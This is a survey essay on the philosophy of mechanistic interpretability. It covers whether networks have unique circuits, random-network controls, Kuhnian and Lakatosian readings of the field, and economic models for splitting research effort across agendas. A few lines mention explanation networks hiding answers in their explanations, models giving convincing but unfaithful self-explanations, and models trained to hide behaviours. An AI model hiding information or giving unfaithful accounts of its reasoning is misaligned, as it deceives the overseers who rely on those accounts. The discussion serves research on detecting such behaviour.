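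Work from 2026 takes the question to language models, with mixed results:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept the task fixed, varied the statistics of the inputs, and obtained different circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These circuits were functionally interchangeable, so the differences did not reflect separate mechanisms.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable.
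- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

The last of these also found that two standard interventions, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Some apparent conflicts between circuits may therefore come from differences in method.

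Even a perfect method would not find the same circuit in every network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) measured every possible set of hidden units in 30 small recurrent networks that had learned to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate. The smallest set that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These accounts do not conflict, because they describe different networks.

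### Controls with random networks

An explanation can also be wrong because the method would have produced one for anything. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that standard statistical methods identified regions that responded to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to neural networks. Its basic control is to run the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which cannot have learned the mechanism in question. The strength of the evidence is then

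p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper tests this on three uses of probes. One set classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. These probes did much better than chance at every layer, but their accuracy could not be statistically distinguished at any layer from that of probes on the 100 random networks. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on BERT than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

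A third set predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. As a control, the researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest of the network. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network they were clearly ahead of the random ones. So the trained layers do add some information about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

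A layer may still contain the information when a probe fails a control. Random layers can pass on what the embeddings contain, so a probe may correctly show that a layer encodes a property and mislead only by suggesting that the layer computed it. Other methods have this weakness too. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable latents in untrained transformers, and a proof that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations of random networks. It also notes that the multiplicity of explanations in XOR networks extends to random ones.

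### The case for one true decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think that much of the field assumes a network has one natural set of parts. They quote Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, who describe the aspiration as "carving neural networks at their joints". One can reconstruct the argument from three premises:

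1. A trained network carries out a definite computation, and its weights and input determine every activation.
2. Some ways of dividing this computation match real divisions in it and others do not, as with Olah's "car detector" and "car and cat detector".
3. One of the matching divisions is the best, whatever anyone wants to know.

If all three are true, researchers should look for that division, and should treat it as a fault in their tools when latents split or change with the random seed.

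The first premise is secure, the second is plausible, and the third is weak. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, and that changing the level of abstraction gives other interpretations. If an account had to cover every possible question about every possible intervention, only the full network would be certain to qualify, and a copy of the network explains nothing. Any shorter account leaves out some interventions, so a realist needs a reason, independent of anyone's purposes, to leave out those and not others.

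A realist could answer that the real parts are whatever stays the same when researchers change their methods. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual latents vary between training runs but the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. This is a good reason to take the subspaces more seriously than the latents. It does not guarantee that only one decomposition is correct, since structure could be stable at several levels at once.

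Méloux and colleagues suggest that even good evidence might never single out one explanation. Their example is the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The example is less damaging to realism than it looks, because physicists can usually convert one formulation into the other. By the test above, that makes them translations, and a realist can accept any number of translations of a true account.

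### The case for a unit that depends on the purpose

Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientific understanding often requires several models suited to different aims. They observe that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. They argue that no level is uniquely the mechanism and that lower levels are no more real than higher ones, so the level that matters in practice depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs, understanding generalisation or detecting deception. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors a unique structure.

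On this view, some apparent anomalies are harmless. A large dictionary that splits one latent into several may just be a more detailed description of the network, like a street map compared with a map of the country.

The best objection to pluralism is that it can excuse failures as well as explain differences in detail. When two sparse autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, learn different latents, neither gives a more detailed account than the other, and the researcher had the same purpose both times. Nested mechanisms don't explain that result either. Usefulness is also a poor guide on its own, because a wrong account can be useful until conditions change. For example, a probe may predict a behaviour from something that merely accompanies it in the test data, and fail when the two no longer occur together.

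### The case for levels that constrain one another

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system does and why, the algorithmic level concerns how it represents information and what steps it takes, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues illustrates the levels with a cash register. The register adds numbers. It might do this with decimal digits, carrying from one column to the next, and either gears or silicon circuits could perform those steps.

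He and colleagues argue that each level contributes something the others can't. For instance, mapping every neuron and connection in a tiny worm was not enough to explain its behaviour. They add that the levels must be consistent, so findings at one level narrow the possibilities at another. They conclude that a full explanation needs all three levels, and that researchers have to investigate further when accounts at different levels clash. This goes beyond pluralism, which could let the conflicting accounts stand.

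The arithmetic networks show how such constraints work. At the computational level, the network adds modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the network can't use the Chinese remainder theorem to split the task exactly, which rules out a family of algorithms. At the implementation level, ReLU neurons don't multiply directly, so anyone who proposes a clock algorithm has to show how groups of neurons produce the products.

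Marr's levels are less helpful with the dispute that concerns interpretability researchers most. Neurons, latents and parameter components are rival ways of describing how a network represents information and which parts perform its computation. They compete within a level rather than corresponding to Marr's three levels of computation, algorithm and implementation, so checking consistency between levels doesn't do much to settle which description is right. Davies and Khakzar identify a related difficulty. Without some prior interpretation, one can apply Marr's scheme to a trained network only trivially, by calling its activation vectors the representations and its forward pass the algorithm. The scheme also needs a description of the task, which is easy to give for modular addition but very hard for a model that holds open-ended conversations.

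### What pluralism forbids

A pluralist has to say what would count against an account, because a view that accepted every account would explain nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to do this. A researcher first specifies which questions about the network an explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. No specification is correct for every purpose, but once the researcher has chosen one, the network determines which explanation or explanations have the smallest error.

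Under this form of pluralism, one cannot accept two accounts that predict different results for the same intervention. The clock and pizza algorithms can both be worth studying, but they can't both fully explain how a given network uses a particular circular representation.

It also forbids changing the purpose to rescue a failed claim. Suppose a developer says that a certain direction is the mechanism behind a dangerous behaviour and that removing it will remove the behaviour. If the behaviour persists, the developer may still use the direction to detect it, but the claim that the direction detects the behaviour is new and weaker. Asking fewer questions also cannot make an explanation unique. An account that answers a set of questions perfectly also answers any smaller set perfectly, so dropping questions cannot rule out any candidate and may admit more.

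If an account fits random networks as well as it fits the trained one, its fit to the trained network is not evidence for it, whatever the researcher's purpose. When several accounts fit equally well, the researcher should report all of them or say that they chose one for convenience. Researchers can still choose questions that favour a preferred unit, but they must state that choice so that readers can recognise it as an assumption rather than a finding.

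The hardest demand concerns overlapping accounts that serve different purposes. In the line-breaking experiment, an auditor who looked only at the J-lens could have wrongly concluded that the model was not tracking the length of each line. Saying that the J-lens is for monitoring and other methods are for explaining behaviour would not excuse the error, because the auditor's conclusion would still be about the same network on the same text.

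## Whether interpretability has a paradigm

Researchers who favour neurons, latents or parameter components disagree about the unit of analysis, but they may agree about nearly everything else. How much they agree matters to anyone who wants to support several approaches at once, because approaches that share an assumption can fail together. Interpretability researchers usually discuss these shared assumptions by asking whether their field has a "paradigm" or is still "pre-paradigmatic", terms borrowed from the philosophy of science.

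### Kuhn and Lakatos

The terms come from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used "paradigm" in two senses. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community is committed to, including its theories, instruments, techniques and values. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, an achievement that other scientists treat as a model. An exemplar such as Newton's *Principia* gives scientists new puzzles, ways to solve them and a standard for judging solutions.

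Kuhn called work within a paradigm normal science and described it as puzzle-solving, because scientists expect each problem to have a solution they can find with familiar methods. An anomaly is a result they can't account for with those methods. Scientists ignore most anomalies or explain them away, but some are harder to dismiss, for example because they cast doubt on equipment in common use. If enough scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, the field is in crisis, and a rival paradigm may replace the old one. A field that has never had a paradigm consists of competing schools, which spend much of their effort arguing over fundamentals.

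*Towards Monosemanticity* is a good candidate for an exemplar in interpretability. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model, and many researchers then did the same with larger models and better autoencoders. Stopping the sparsity penalty from shrinking the activations was a puzzle of normal science, since researchers knew what a solution would look like. The discovery that different random seeds give different latents is more like an anomaly, because it casts doubt on the idea that sparse autoencoders, the equipment in common use, detect a network's own features.

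The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought of science in terms of research programmes. A programme has a hard core of central claims that its scientists refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails (*Imre Lakatos*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). Newton's laws predict a planet's position only when combined with assumptions about the other bodies that pull on it, so when a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers could keep the laws and look for an unseen body. Lakatos thought this was reasonable as long as the programme was progressive, meaning that it made predictions its rivals did not and some of those predictions came true. A programme whose scientists only explain failures afterwards is degenerating, although it may recover.

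The hard core of work on sparse autoencoders might be the claim that activations are sums of a few feature directions. The protective belt would include assumptions about the right dictionary size, sparsity penalty and layer. When autoencoders trained with different seeds learn different features, a defender can reply that the network has more features than the dictionary can hold, which changes the belt but not the core.

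Whether the programme is progressive is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California worked as predicted, but Arora and colleagues managed a similar edit with neurons, so the result does not favour latents over neurons, their main rival. The superposition hypothesis leads to a distinctive prediction about smaller networks. Cammarata's versions of InceptionV1 went against that prediction, though so far this is one company's result on one image classifier.

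### Sharkey's waves

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, which it inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with artificial neural networks. This paradigm includes the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, that several representations can be added together in the same neurons, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones.

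The methods have precedents too. Looking for the images that most excite an artificial neuron is much like what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959. Ablation resembles burning or cooling part of a brain. Neuroscientists were using sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, in the 1990s. The standards for a good result are also similar. Interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021, much as neuroscientists had reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005.

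Within this large paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes smaller ones, which he calls waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, some people doubted that deep networks contained any understandable structure, so finding some was a contribution in itself. The wave ended in a crisis over polysemantic neurons. Sharkey finds this curious, because neuroscientists had known for years about similar cells, which they describe as having mixed selectivity. The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition* and took the latent as its unit of analysis.

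By 2025, Sharkey thought the second wave was in crisis too. Besides the practical problems with dictionaries, he lists several gaps in the theory. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, or a general way to decide where a feature with several dimensions begins and ends. The theory also does not explain why features have the positions they do relative to one another, or make clear what it means for one representation to span several layers or attention heads.

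Sharkey tentatively suggests parameter decomposition as a basis for a third wave. He helped develop the method and works at Goodfire, so he has an interest in the answer. If a feature is whatever activates a mechanism, then multidimensional features come from multidimensional mechanisms, and features lie where they do because of the mechanisms that later act on them. A single mechanism can also include weights from several layers. Sharkey stresses that these are solutions in theory, and that a new wave would need agreement among researchers and methods that work on larger models.

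Later results only partly support him. VPD removes the second wave's anomaly about dictionary size but not the one about random seeds, and researchers still need another step to assemble any mechanism that spans several layers.

The neuron's return in 2026 is a bigger problem for the idea of successive waves. Neurons were a first-wave unit, and they became a serious candidate again partly because researchers had better tools for examining them. This looks more like the recovery of a degenerating programme, which Lakatos allowed for, than the replacement of one paradigm by another.

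Whether the field inherited a paradigm also depends on how specific a paradigm has to be. One commenter on Sharkey's post pointed out that almost every experimental science removes things and watches what happens. The belief that networks represent things gives a researcher much less guidance than an exemplar does. Induction heads may be an exemplar in the narrow sense. When attribution graphs left out the step that matches the two "Aunts", Ameisen and colleagues counted this as a shortcoming of their method, so they were treating the induction-head explanation as a standard. But a few small exemplars do not amount to agreement about the whole field.

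Sharkey accepts that the matter is subjective. He sees the field as a branch of computational neuroscience, but thinks someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic. Within machine learning, its researchers are still trying to establish an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices.

### Is decomposing weights a new paradigm?

In the first comment on the post, Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's description of the new approach. He defined a mechanism as a circuit of decomposed activations, and the passage still made sense. If the same description fits the older methods, parameter decomposition may just be the second wave applied to parameters instead of activations. Sharkey replied that he had not called it a new paradigm or even a new wave. He also thought that a method designed to solve the second wave's problems would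 naturally resemble it.

Whether parameter decomposition is a new research programme, in Lakatos's sense, depends on what the hard core of the existing programme is. The 2020 article on circuits proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. If that is the hard core, parameter decomposition is a new programme, because its supporters think mechanisms are fundamental. But the core could instead be that a network is a sum of simple parts, only a few of which matter on any one input. In that case, parameter decomposition keeps the core and changes only what researchers divide up.

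Shai's objection is persuasive on the second reading, which is closer to how the methods work. Researchers train both kinds of decomposition to add up to something in the original network while using few parts at a time. If a network's computation did not divide this way, both would fail. Each can also fail on its own, for example if an autoencoder picks up patterns in the data that the network ignores.

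Another commenter questioned Sharkey's claim that no mechanism can go missing as long as the components add up to the original weights. Suppose two mechanisms both need the same weight at its full value of 1. If each had its own component containing that weight, the components would add up to 2. The decomposition could avoid this by putting the shared weight in a third component, active whenever either mechanism is. But then neither mechanism would be a single component, and researchers would have to assemble each mechanism from pieces, much as they now assemble circuits from latents.

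### The view that the field lacks a good paradigm

Some people who call interpretability pre-paradigmatic mean that it has no satisfactory paradigm for the problems that matter most. Sharkey thinks the field inherited a paradigm, but he is also unhappy with it, so the dispute is partly about words. The more substantial question is whether any current ideas are good enough to build on. A good paradigm should have strong evidence behind it, apply to many cases and lead to useful predictions.

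The description of a transformer as a series of blocks that read from and add to a residual stream does well by these standards. It follows from the architecture and has helped researchers find many circuits. But it is too low-level to answer some of the most important questions, just as a complete description of an animal's chemistry would not make it obvious what the animal was trying to do.

The linear representation hypothesis is at a more useful level but is hard to test. If a researcher looks for a direction and fails to find one, the data may be poor, the model may not have learned the property, or the model may represent it along a curve. The superposition hypothesis applies widely and has inspired much work, but polysemantic neurons, the main evidence for it, have other possible explanations.

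Sharkey and Shai agree that computational neuroscience has made slow progress, but they differ over why. Sharkey emphasises how hard it is to do this research on brains, while Shai suspects that the framework is also wrong. Researchers can record and change anything they like in an artificial network, yet the same approach has made only limited progress there, which Shai regards as weak evidence against it. An earlier study of a microprocessor gives his suspicion some support. Standard neuroscience methods, such as disabling parts of the chip, failed to reveal its structure, even though engineers knew exactly how it worked.

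Kuhn might have called this a crisis rather than a pre-paradigm period, if researchers once agreed on the ideas they now doubt. They do seem to agree on many of the puzzles. Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 list of open problems had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities.

### Intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) divides the field differently, into an intrinsic and a post-hoc paradigm. Researchers in the intrinsic paradigm believe that people can explain only models designed to be explainable, such as decision trees. Those in the post-hoc paradigm believe that people can also explain an ordinary model after training, although this may be very difficult. By this definition, nearly all the work on neurons, latents, circuits and parameter components belongs to the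 post-hoc paradigm, however much its researchers disagree.

Madsen and colleagues find few successes with either intrinsically interpretable models or post-hoc explanations. In supposedly intrinsic models, often only one part is interpretable. A neural module network, for example, answers a question by running a readable sequence of steps such as "find" and "filter", but each step is itself a neural network that may not do what its name suggests. Researchers also keep proposing post-hoc methods that others then show to be unreliable. Madsen and colleagues' examples of these methods are mostly probes, pictures of what activates a neuron, and scores for the importance of each input word or pixel, so their criticism is weaker against circuits that researchers have tested by intervening on the original network.

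They describe three possible new paradigms, all of which involve training a model to be explainable without restricting its architecture:

- Researchers can train a model so that an existing explanation method becomes accurate for it. When they train a second network to produce the explanations, however, it may learn to hide the answer in the explanation.
- They can train a model so that the accuracy of an explanation is easy to measure. A common test of whether a word matters is to delete it, but the prediction may change simply because the model has never seen text with gaps. Training on text with gaps makes the test fairer.
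- A model can explain its own answers. Madsen and colleagues consider this dangerous, because people train models to give convincing explanations without knowing how the models reached their answers.

The two existing paradigms are only partly rivals. Madsen and colleagues suggest that intrinsic models may suit critical decisions, while post-hoc explanations may suit drug discovery, where scientists can test the resulting hypotheses by experiment. Davies and Khakzar draw a different division, between methods that explain a model's outputs by its inputs and the study of its internal representations. They compare the first to behaviourism in psychology and the second to the cognitive revolution that followed it, but regard the two as complementary.

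### "Mechanistic" as the name of a community

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic". The strictest covers only research that identifies causal steps inside a network, and a looser technical meaning covers any research on a network's internals. In the other two meanings, which are cultural, "mechanistic interpretability" is either the work of one community, many of whose members came to the subject because of concerns about AI risk, or all interpretability research.

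Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. In computer vision, the two methods did differ. But when the new community turned to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing had already been studying them for years with probes, attention patterns and single neurons. The newcomers mostly shared their work on blogs and forums until 2023, and each group overlooked much of what the other did. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention a popular guide that classified activation patching as mechanistic but classified the paper it credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. Other researchers had introduced patching two years before that paper.

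In Kuhn's account, scientists acquire a paradigm through their training, so some of the agreement in mechanistic interpretability may come from shared mentors, funders and reading rather than from evidence. For example, Anthropic's choices have had a large influence, and its early success with sparse autoencoders prompted a rush of similar work. The separation between the communities also slowed the spread of controls against misleading results. By 2019 researchers in natural language processing had found that probes could appear to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* was still warning about the lack of such controls in 2025.

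### What the main agendas share

When Shai asked what researchers should do differently if the field does or does not have a paradigm, Sharkey said he wasn't sure the answer had much practical importance. That seems right about the label, but the assumptions behind it matter more, because pursuing two agendas at once reduces risk only to the extent that they can fail for different reasons.

| Assumption | Agendas that depend on it | Agendas that do not |
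|---|---|---|
| People can explain a network that nobody designed to be explained | neurons, latents, circuits, parameter components, causal abstraction, activation oracles | intrinsically interpretable models |
| The network divides into parts that people can understand separately | neurons, latents, attribution graphs, parameter components | influence functions, learning mechanics |
| Only a few parts matter on any one input | latents, attribution graphs, parameter components, the J-space | causal abstraction, influence functions |
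| The contributions of the parts add up | latents, attribution graphs, parameter components, the J-space | causal abstraction, activation oracles |
| The natural parts are single neurons | neurons | latents, parameter components, causal abstraction |
| The inputs that researchers study resemble the cases that matter | almost all | direct reading of the weights |

A laboratory that works on latents, attribution graphs and parameter components has three agendas that all depend on the first four assumptions. Research on neurons is a partial hedge because it does not have to assume sparsity, though it still requires parts that people can understand separately. Arora and colleagues found sparse circuits among the model's existing neurons, without training a dictionary to be sparse. If many neurons turned out to matter at once, explanations would be longer, but the neurons would still be there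 to study. Causal abstraction and influence functions differ more from the rest, but they answer different questions, so they cannot simply replace the other approaches if those fail.

Adding another unit does little to address the last assumption. If a dangerous behaviour appears only on inputs nobody has tried, researchers could miss it whether they look at neurons, latents or subcomponents. They would need to vary the inputs to reduce that risk.

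## How to divide effort between competing approaches

Two agendas that share an assumption can both fail if that assumption is wrong, so pursuing both reduces risk less than it may seem to. Economists and philosophers of science have modelled how much a group gains by dividing its people among several approaches to a problem. The early modellers were thinking of aircraft, molecules and medicines, but their reasoning applies to any field with limited staff and no agreement about what will work.

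### Parallel development

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) considered when the US Air Force should pay for several competing designs instead of choosing one at the start. The case for parallel development is clearest when the military wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

Suppose, for example, that the final cost of any design is equally likely to be anywhere between $100 million and $200 million, and a $6 million prototype reveals it. On average, a single design will cost $150 million, the cheapest of two $133 million, the cheapest of three $125 million and the cheapest of four $120 million. The second prototype therefore saves $17 million and the third $8 million, but the fourth saves only $5 million, which is less than it costs, so the buyer should build three. If prototypes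 cost $20 million, one design would be enough. One would also be enough if the buyer knew the final cost would be between $145 million and $155 million, because a second prototype would save less than $2 million.

Parallel work is worthwhile here because the buyer can drop the worse designs before spending most of the money. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* adds that it may even be worth finishing several systems and testing them before deciding which to produce. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, considers projects of which most are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. In that case, the best number to try falls as the cost of each trial rises.

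A research agenda is hard to judge from a prototype. Sparse autoencoders gave encouraging results on a one-layer model in 2023, two years before Paulo and Belrose reported how much the latents depend on the random seed.

### The division of cognitive labour

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks whether a group of sensible scientists can divide its work badly. In one of his hypothetical cases, chemists are looking for the structure of an important molecule. Each has a better chance with X-ray crystallography than with guesswork and model-building, so they all choose crystallography, but it turns out that only model-building can reveal this molecule's structure.

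Kitcher's simplest model assumes that each extra person on a method adds less than the one before. The following example uses the same curve with invented numbers. A field has 100 researchers and two agendas, A and B. With n researchers, their chances of success are

P_A(n) = 0.4 × (1 − e^(−n/30))

P_B(n) = 0.2 × (1 − e^(−n/30))

The first number in each formula is the agenda's chance of success with unlimited staff. A team of 30 reaches 63% of that limit, and a team of 60 reaches 86%.

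With everyone on A, the field succeeds with probability 0.39. If 60 people work on A and 40 on B, A's chance falls to 0.35 and B has a chance of 0.15. If the two successes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.35)(1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.44

The field gains by dividing its effort because the hundredth person on A raises the chance of success by only about 0.0005, while the first person on B would raise it by 0.004, eight times as much. The exact split matters little, since putting anywhere from 50 to 80 people on A gives at least a 0.43 chance of success.

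Kitcher makes the simplifying assumption that the two methods can't both succeed. The best number to assign to the first method is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where N is the size of the field, p₁ and p₂ are the two limits, and k measures how quickly extra people bring results. In the example k is 1/30, so n is about 60 and the chance of success is 0.49.

If instead B can succeed only where A does, the 40 people on B add nothing, and the split gives 0.35, which is worse than the 0.39 from putting everyone on A. The dependence is weaker if B needs A's main assumption to be true but either team could still fail for reasons of its own. B can then sometimes succeed when A fails through bad luck, and the split gives 0.37, which is still below 0.39.

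The 60/40 split is better than concentrating on A as long as A also succeeds in less than 73% of the cases where B does. For latents and parameter components, which share most of their assumptions, that percentage could be high. Estimating it matters more than estimating either agenda's prospects precisely, and is probably harder.

### Conditions that favour spreading or concentrating

The table changes one assumption of the example at a time. Except in the second row, any successes are independent.

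| Change to the example | Everyone on A | 60 on A, 40 on B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.44 | spreading |
| B can succeed only where A does | 0.39 | 0.35 | concentrating |
| A team of fewer than 60 achieves nothing | 0.39 | 0.35 | concentrating |
| Half of each agenda's work also helps the other | 0.39 | 0.49 | spreading |
| There is time for only a quarter of the work | 0.23 | 0.21 | concentrating |
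| After a fifth of the work, researchers learn which agendas can succeed, and can move | 0.50 | 0.50 | being able to switch |

A minimum team size favours concentrating only if the field can't fill two teams. With a minimum of 50, an even split would still give 0.43. Kitcher also considers a smoother version, in which returns grow slowly at first, speed up once a team reaches critical mass and then level off. The field should bring both methods to that level if it has enough people. If it has enough for only one, dividing them can still be better when the methods have similar prospects. Small fields should concentrate even without a minimum. With the curves above, a field of fewer than 30 people should put everyone on A.

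In the row on shared results, each researcher on one agenda counts as half a researcher on the other, provided that someone is working on the other agenda to use the results. Splitting then sets A back very little. In interpretability, for example, researchers can test neurons, activation oracles and other tools on the same models trained to hide a behaviour. But agendas that can use each other's results are likely to share assumptions. If B could succeed only where A did, the split would give 0.37 even with this much sharing, so concentrating would remain slightly better.

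With a tight deadline, 100 people get only as much done as a much smaller group would with more time, so they should concentrate on one agenda, as a small group should. If B were much quicker than A, that agenda might have to be B. Plenty of time also weakens the case for working on both at once, because researchers can try one agenda after the other. Given twice the original time, putting everyone on A and then everyone on B would succeed with probability 0.50, compared with 0.51 for a 60/40 split throughout. But the split is likely to succeed sooner, with a 0.44 chance of success by the halfway point, compared with 0.39 for starting with A.

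Kitcher treats urgency differently in a second model, about two incompatible theories with probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains u₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses the same amount. Dividing the work yields a smaller gain, u₂, if it settles the question, and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it, dividing is better when

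p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose p is 0.5 and u₂ is half of u₁. The left side is then 0.25u₁. With probabilities of 51% and 49%, the right side is 0.02u₁, so the community should divide its effort. With 70% and 30%, the right side is 0.4u₁, so the community should concentrate on the approach with the higher probability. Urgency makes u₁ large relative to u₂, which favours concentrating effort.

In the last row, the field does equally well whether it starts with both agendas or with A alone, because it moves everyone to B if A proves hopeless. Starting with both matters more when researchers need to compare early results, as with Nelson's prototypes, or when a team on B would need years to build expertise. In those cases, the chance to learn is a reason to spread effort at first and concentrate it later. This approach helps only if the early evidence is reliable and researchers are willing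 to leave an agenda on which they have built their careers.

### One researcher, one laboratory and the community

The best choice for the community may not be the best for its members. Kitcher's crystallographers are devoted to the truth, so they all choose the method most likely to give the answer, even when the community would do better to divide them between methods. He contrasts them with chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who worked on it has an equal chance of the prize, so each person's chance is P(n)/n, where n is the number of people working on the method and P(n) is the probability that they succeed.

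In the invented example, if all 100 researchers work on A, each has about a 0.004 chance of success, while the first to move to B would have a 0.007 chance. Researchers therefore move to B until about 22 are working on it. Under Kitcher's assumption that A and B can't both succeed, this split gives the community a 0.47 chance of success, which is close to the best possible 0.49 and much better than the 0.39 from everyone working on A.

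A minimum team size can prevent this. If a team of fewer than 30 would achieve nothing on B, nobody has a reason to switch from A by themselves. But the head of a 30-person laboratory could move the whole group to B and raise each member's chance of the prize from 0.0039 to 0.0042. Kitcher concludes that a certain amount of autocracy in laboratories may help the community.

In practice, the first scientist to make a discovery usually receives nearly all the credit, and the second receives little, however hard they worked. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this seemingly unfair custom helps to divide labour well. Scientists weigh a programme's chance of success against the credit they could personally expect from it, so some leave a crowded programme for a less promising one.

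*Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Strevens's defence depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. If the first reported result is often wrong, rewarding only the researchers who report it gives others too little reason to check it. This matters in interpretability, where controls such as networks with random weights have undermined some findings years after publication.

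Competition can also produce too much research of one kind. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* finds that some duplication is justified under uncertainty because it makes success more likely, but that competing firms may duplicate each other's work more than is good for society.

A field can pursue several approaches even if each laboratory pursues only one. Suppose 80 people already work on A and a laboratory has 20 more to assign. Putting all 20 on A raises the field's chance of success by about 0.01, while putting them all on B raises it by 0.06, assuming the two approaches succeed or fail independently. But a laboratory that could use only its own results should put everyone on A, where its team would succeed with probability 0.19, compared with 0.10 on B. Splitting so small a team would also be worse than putting everyone on A. If results are published openly,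 the laboratory can benefit from whichever approach succeeds, so its interests are closer to the field's.

### How quickly scientists should share results

In the models so far, the chances of success are known. Zollman (2007) modeled scientists who have to learn them, and whose choices determine what evidence they get. Each scientist can use an old treatment that works half the time or a new one that works either slightly more or slightly less often. Each uses whichever treatment currently seems better, sees the results for their own and their colleagues' patients, and updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule. If everyone goes back to the old treatment, nobody collects evidence about the new one, so a mistaken belief that it is worse can become permanent.

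In Zollman's simulations, communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed sooner but were more often wrong. An unlucky run of results could persuade the whole community at once to abandon the better treatment. When each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, a few were likely to continue with the better treatment long enough to show that it worked.

Zollman's real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that does not show the relevant species well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea around 1980 and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

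Neurons may have had a similar history as a unit of analysis. After they scored poorly in 2023, much of the field had little reason to collect more evidence about them, but better tools later gave much more favourable results. The comparison is only suggestive because researchers still dispute how much of the improvement is real.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that restricting communication helps only under narrow conditions. Zollman had used success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. With rates that close, the better treatment succeeds in fewer than half of 1,000 trials about 46% of the time, so the results can easily mislead researchers. At a rate of 0.525, that happens about 5% of the time.

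They ran at least 10,000 simulations at each setting, comparing full communication with a ring in which each scientist has two neighbours. For ten scientists who each make 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points at a rate of 0.51 and disappeared by 0.525. The advantage was also smaller in larger communities. With 100 scientists and the original rates, full communication led to the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. But agreement took an average of 20 rounds with full communication and 1,977 with the ring.

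Restricting communication therefore helps mainly when there are few researchers, little data and only a small difference between the options. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues recommend other remedies, which don't require a community to ignore good evidence. It can require more data before it accepts or rejects a theory, or rely on members who continue to explore the less promising option. In a related model where scientists sometimes try the option they think is worse, full communication can do better than the ring network.

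One part of Zollman's work survives this criticism. In a 2010 extension, he argued that a community needs transient diversity, meaning its members should disagree long enough to test the alternatives and then agree. Rosenstock and colleagues found that transient diversity was needed in all the models they discussed. In Zollman's models, either limited communication or stubborn initial beliefs could preserve diversity, but communities with both often failed to settle on the better option in the time allowed. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022), Wu and O'Connor likewise warn that whatever maintains diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

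### Followers and mavericks

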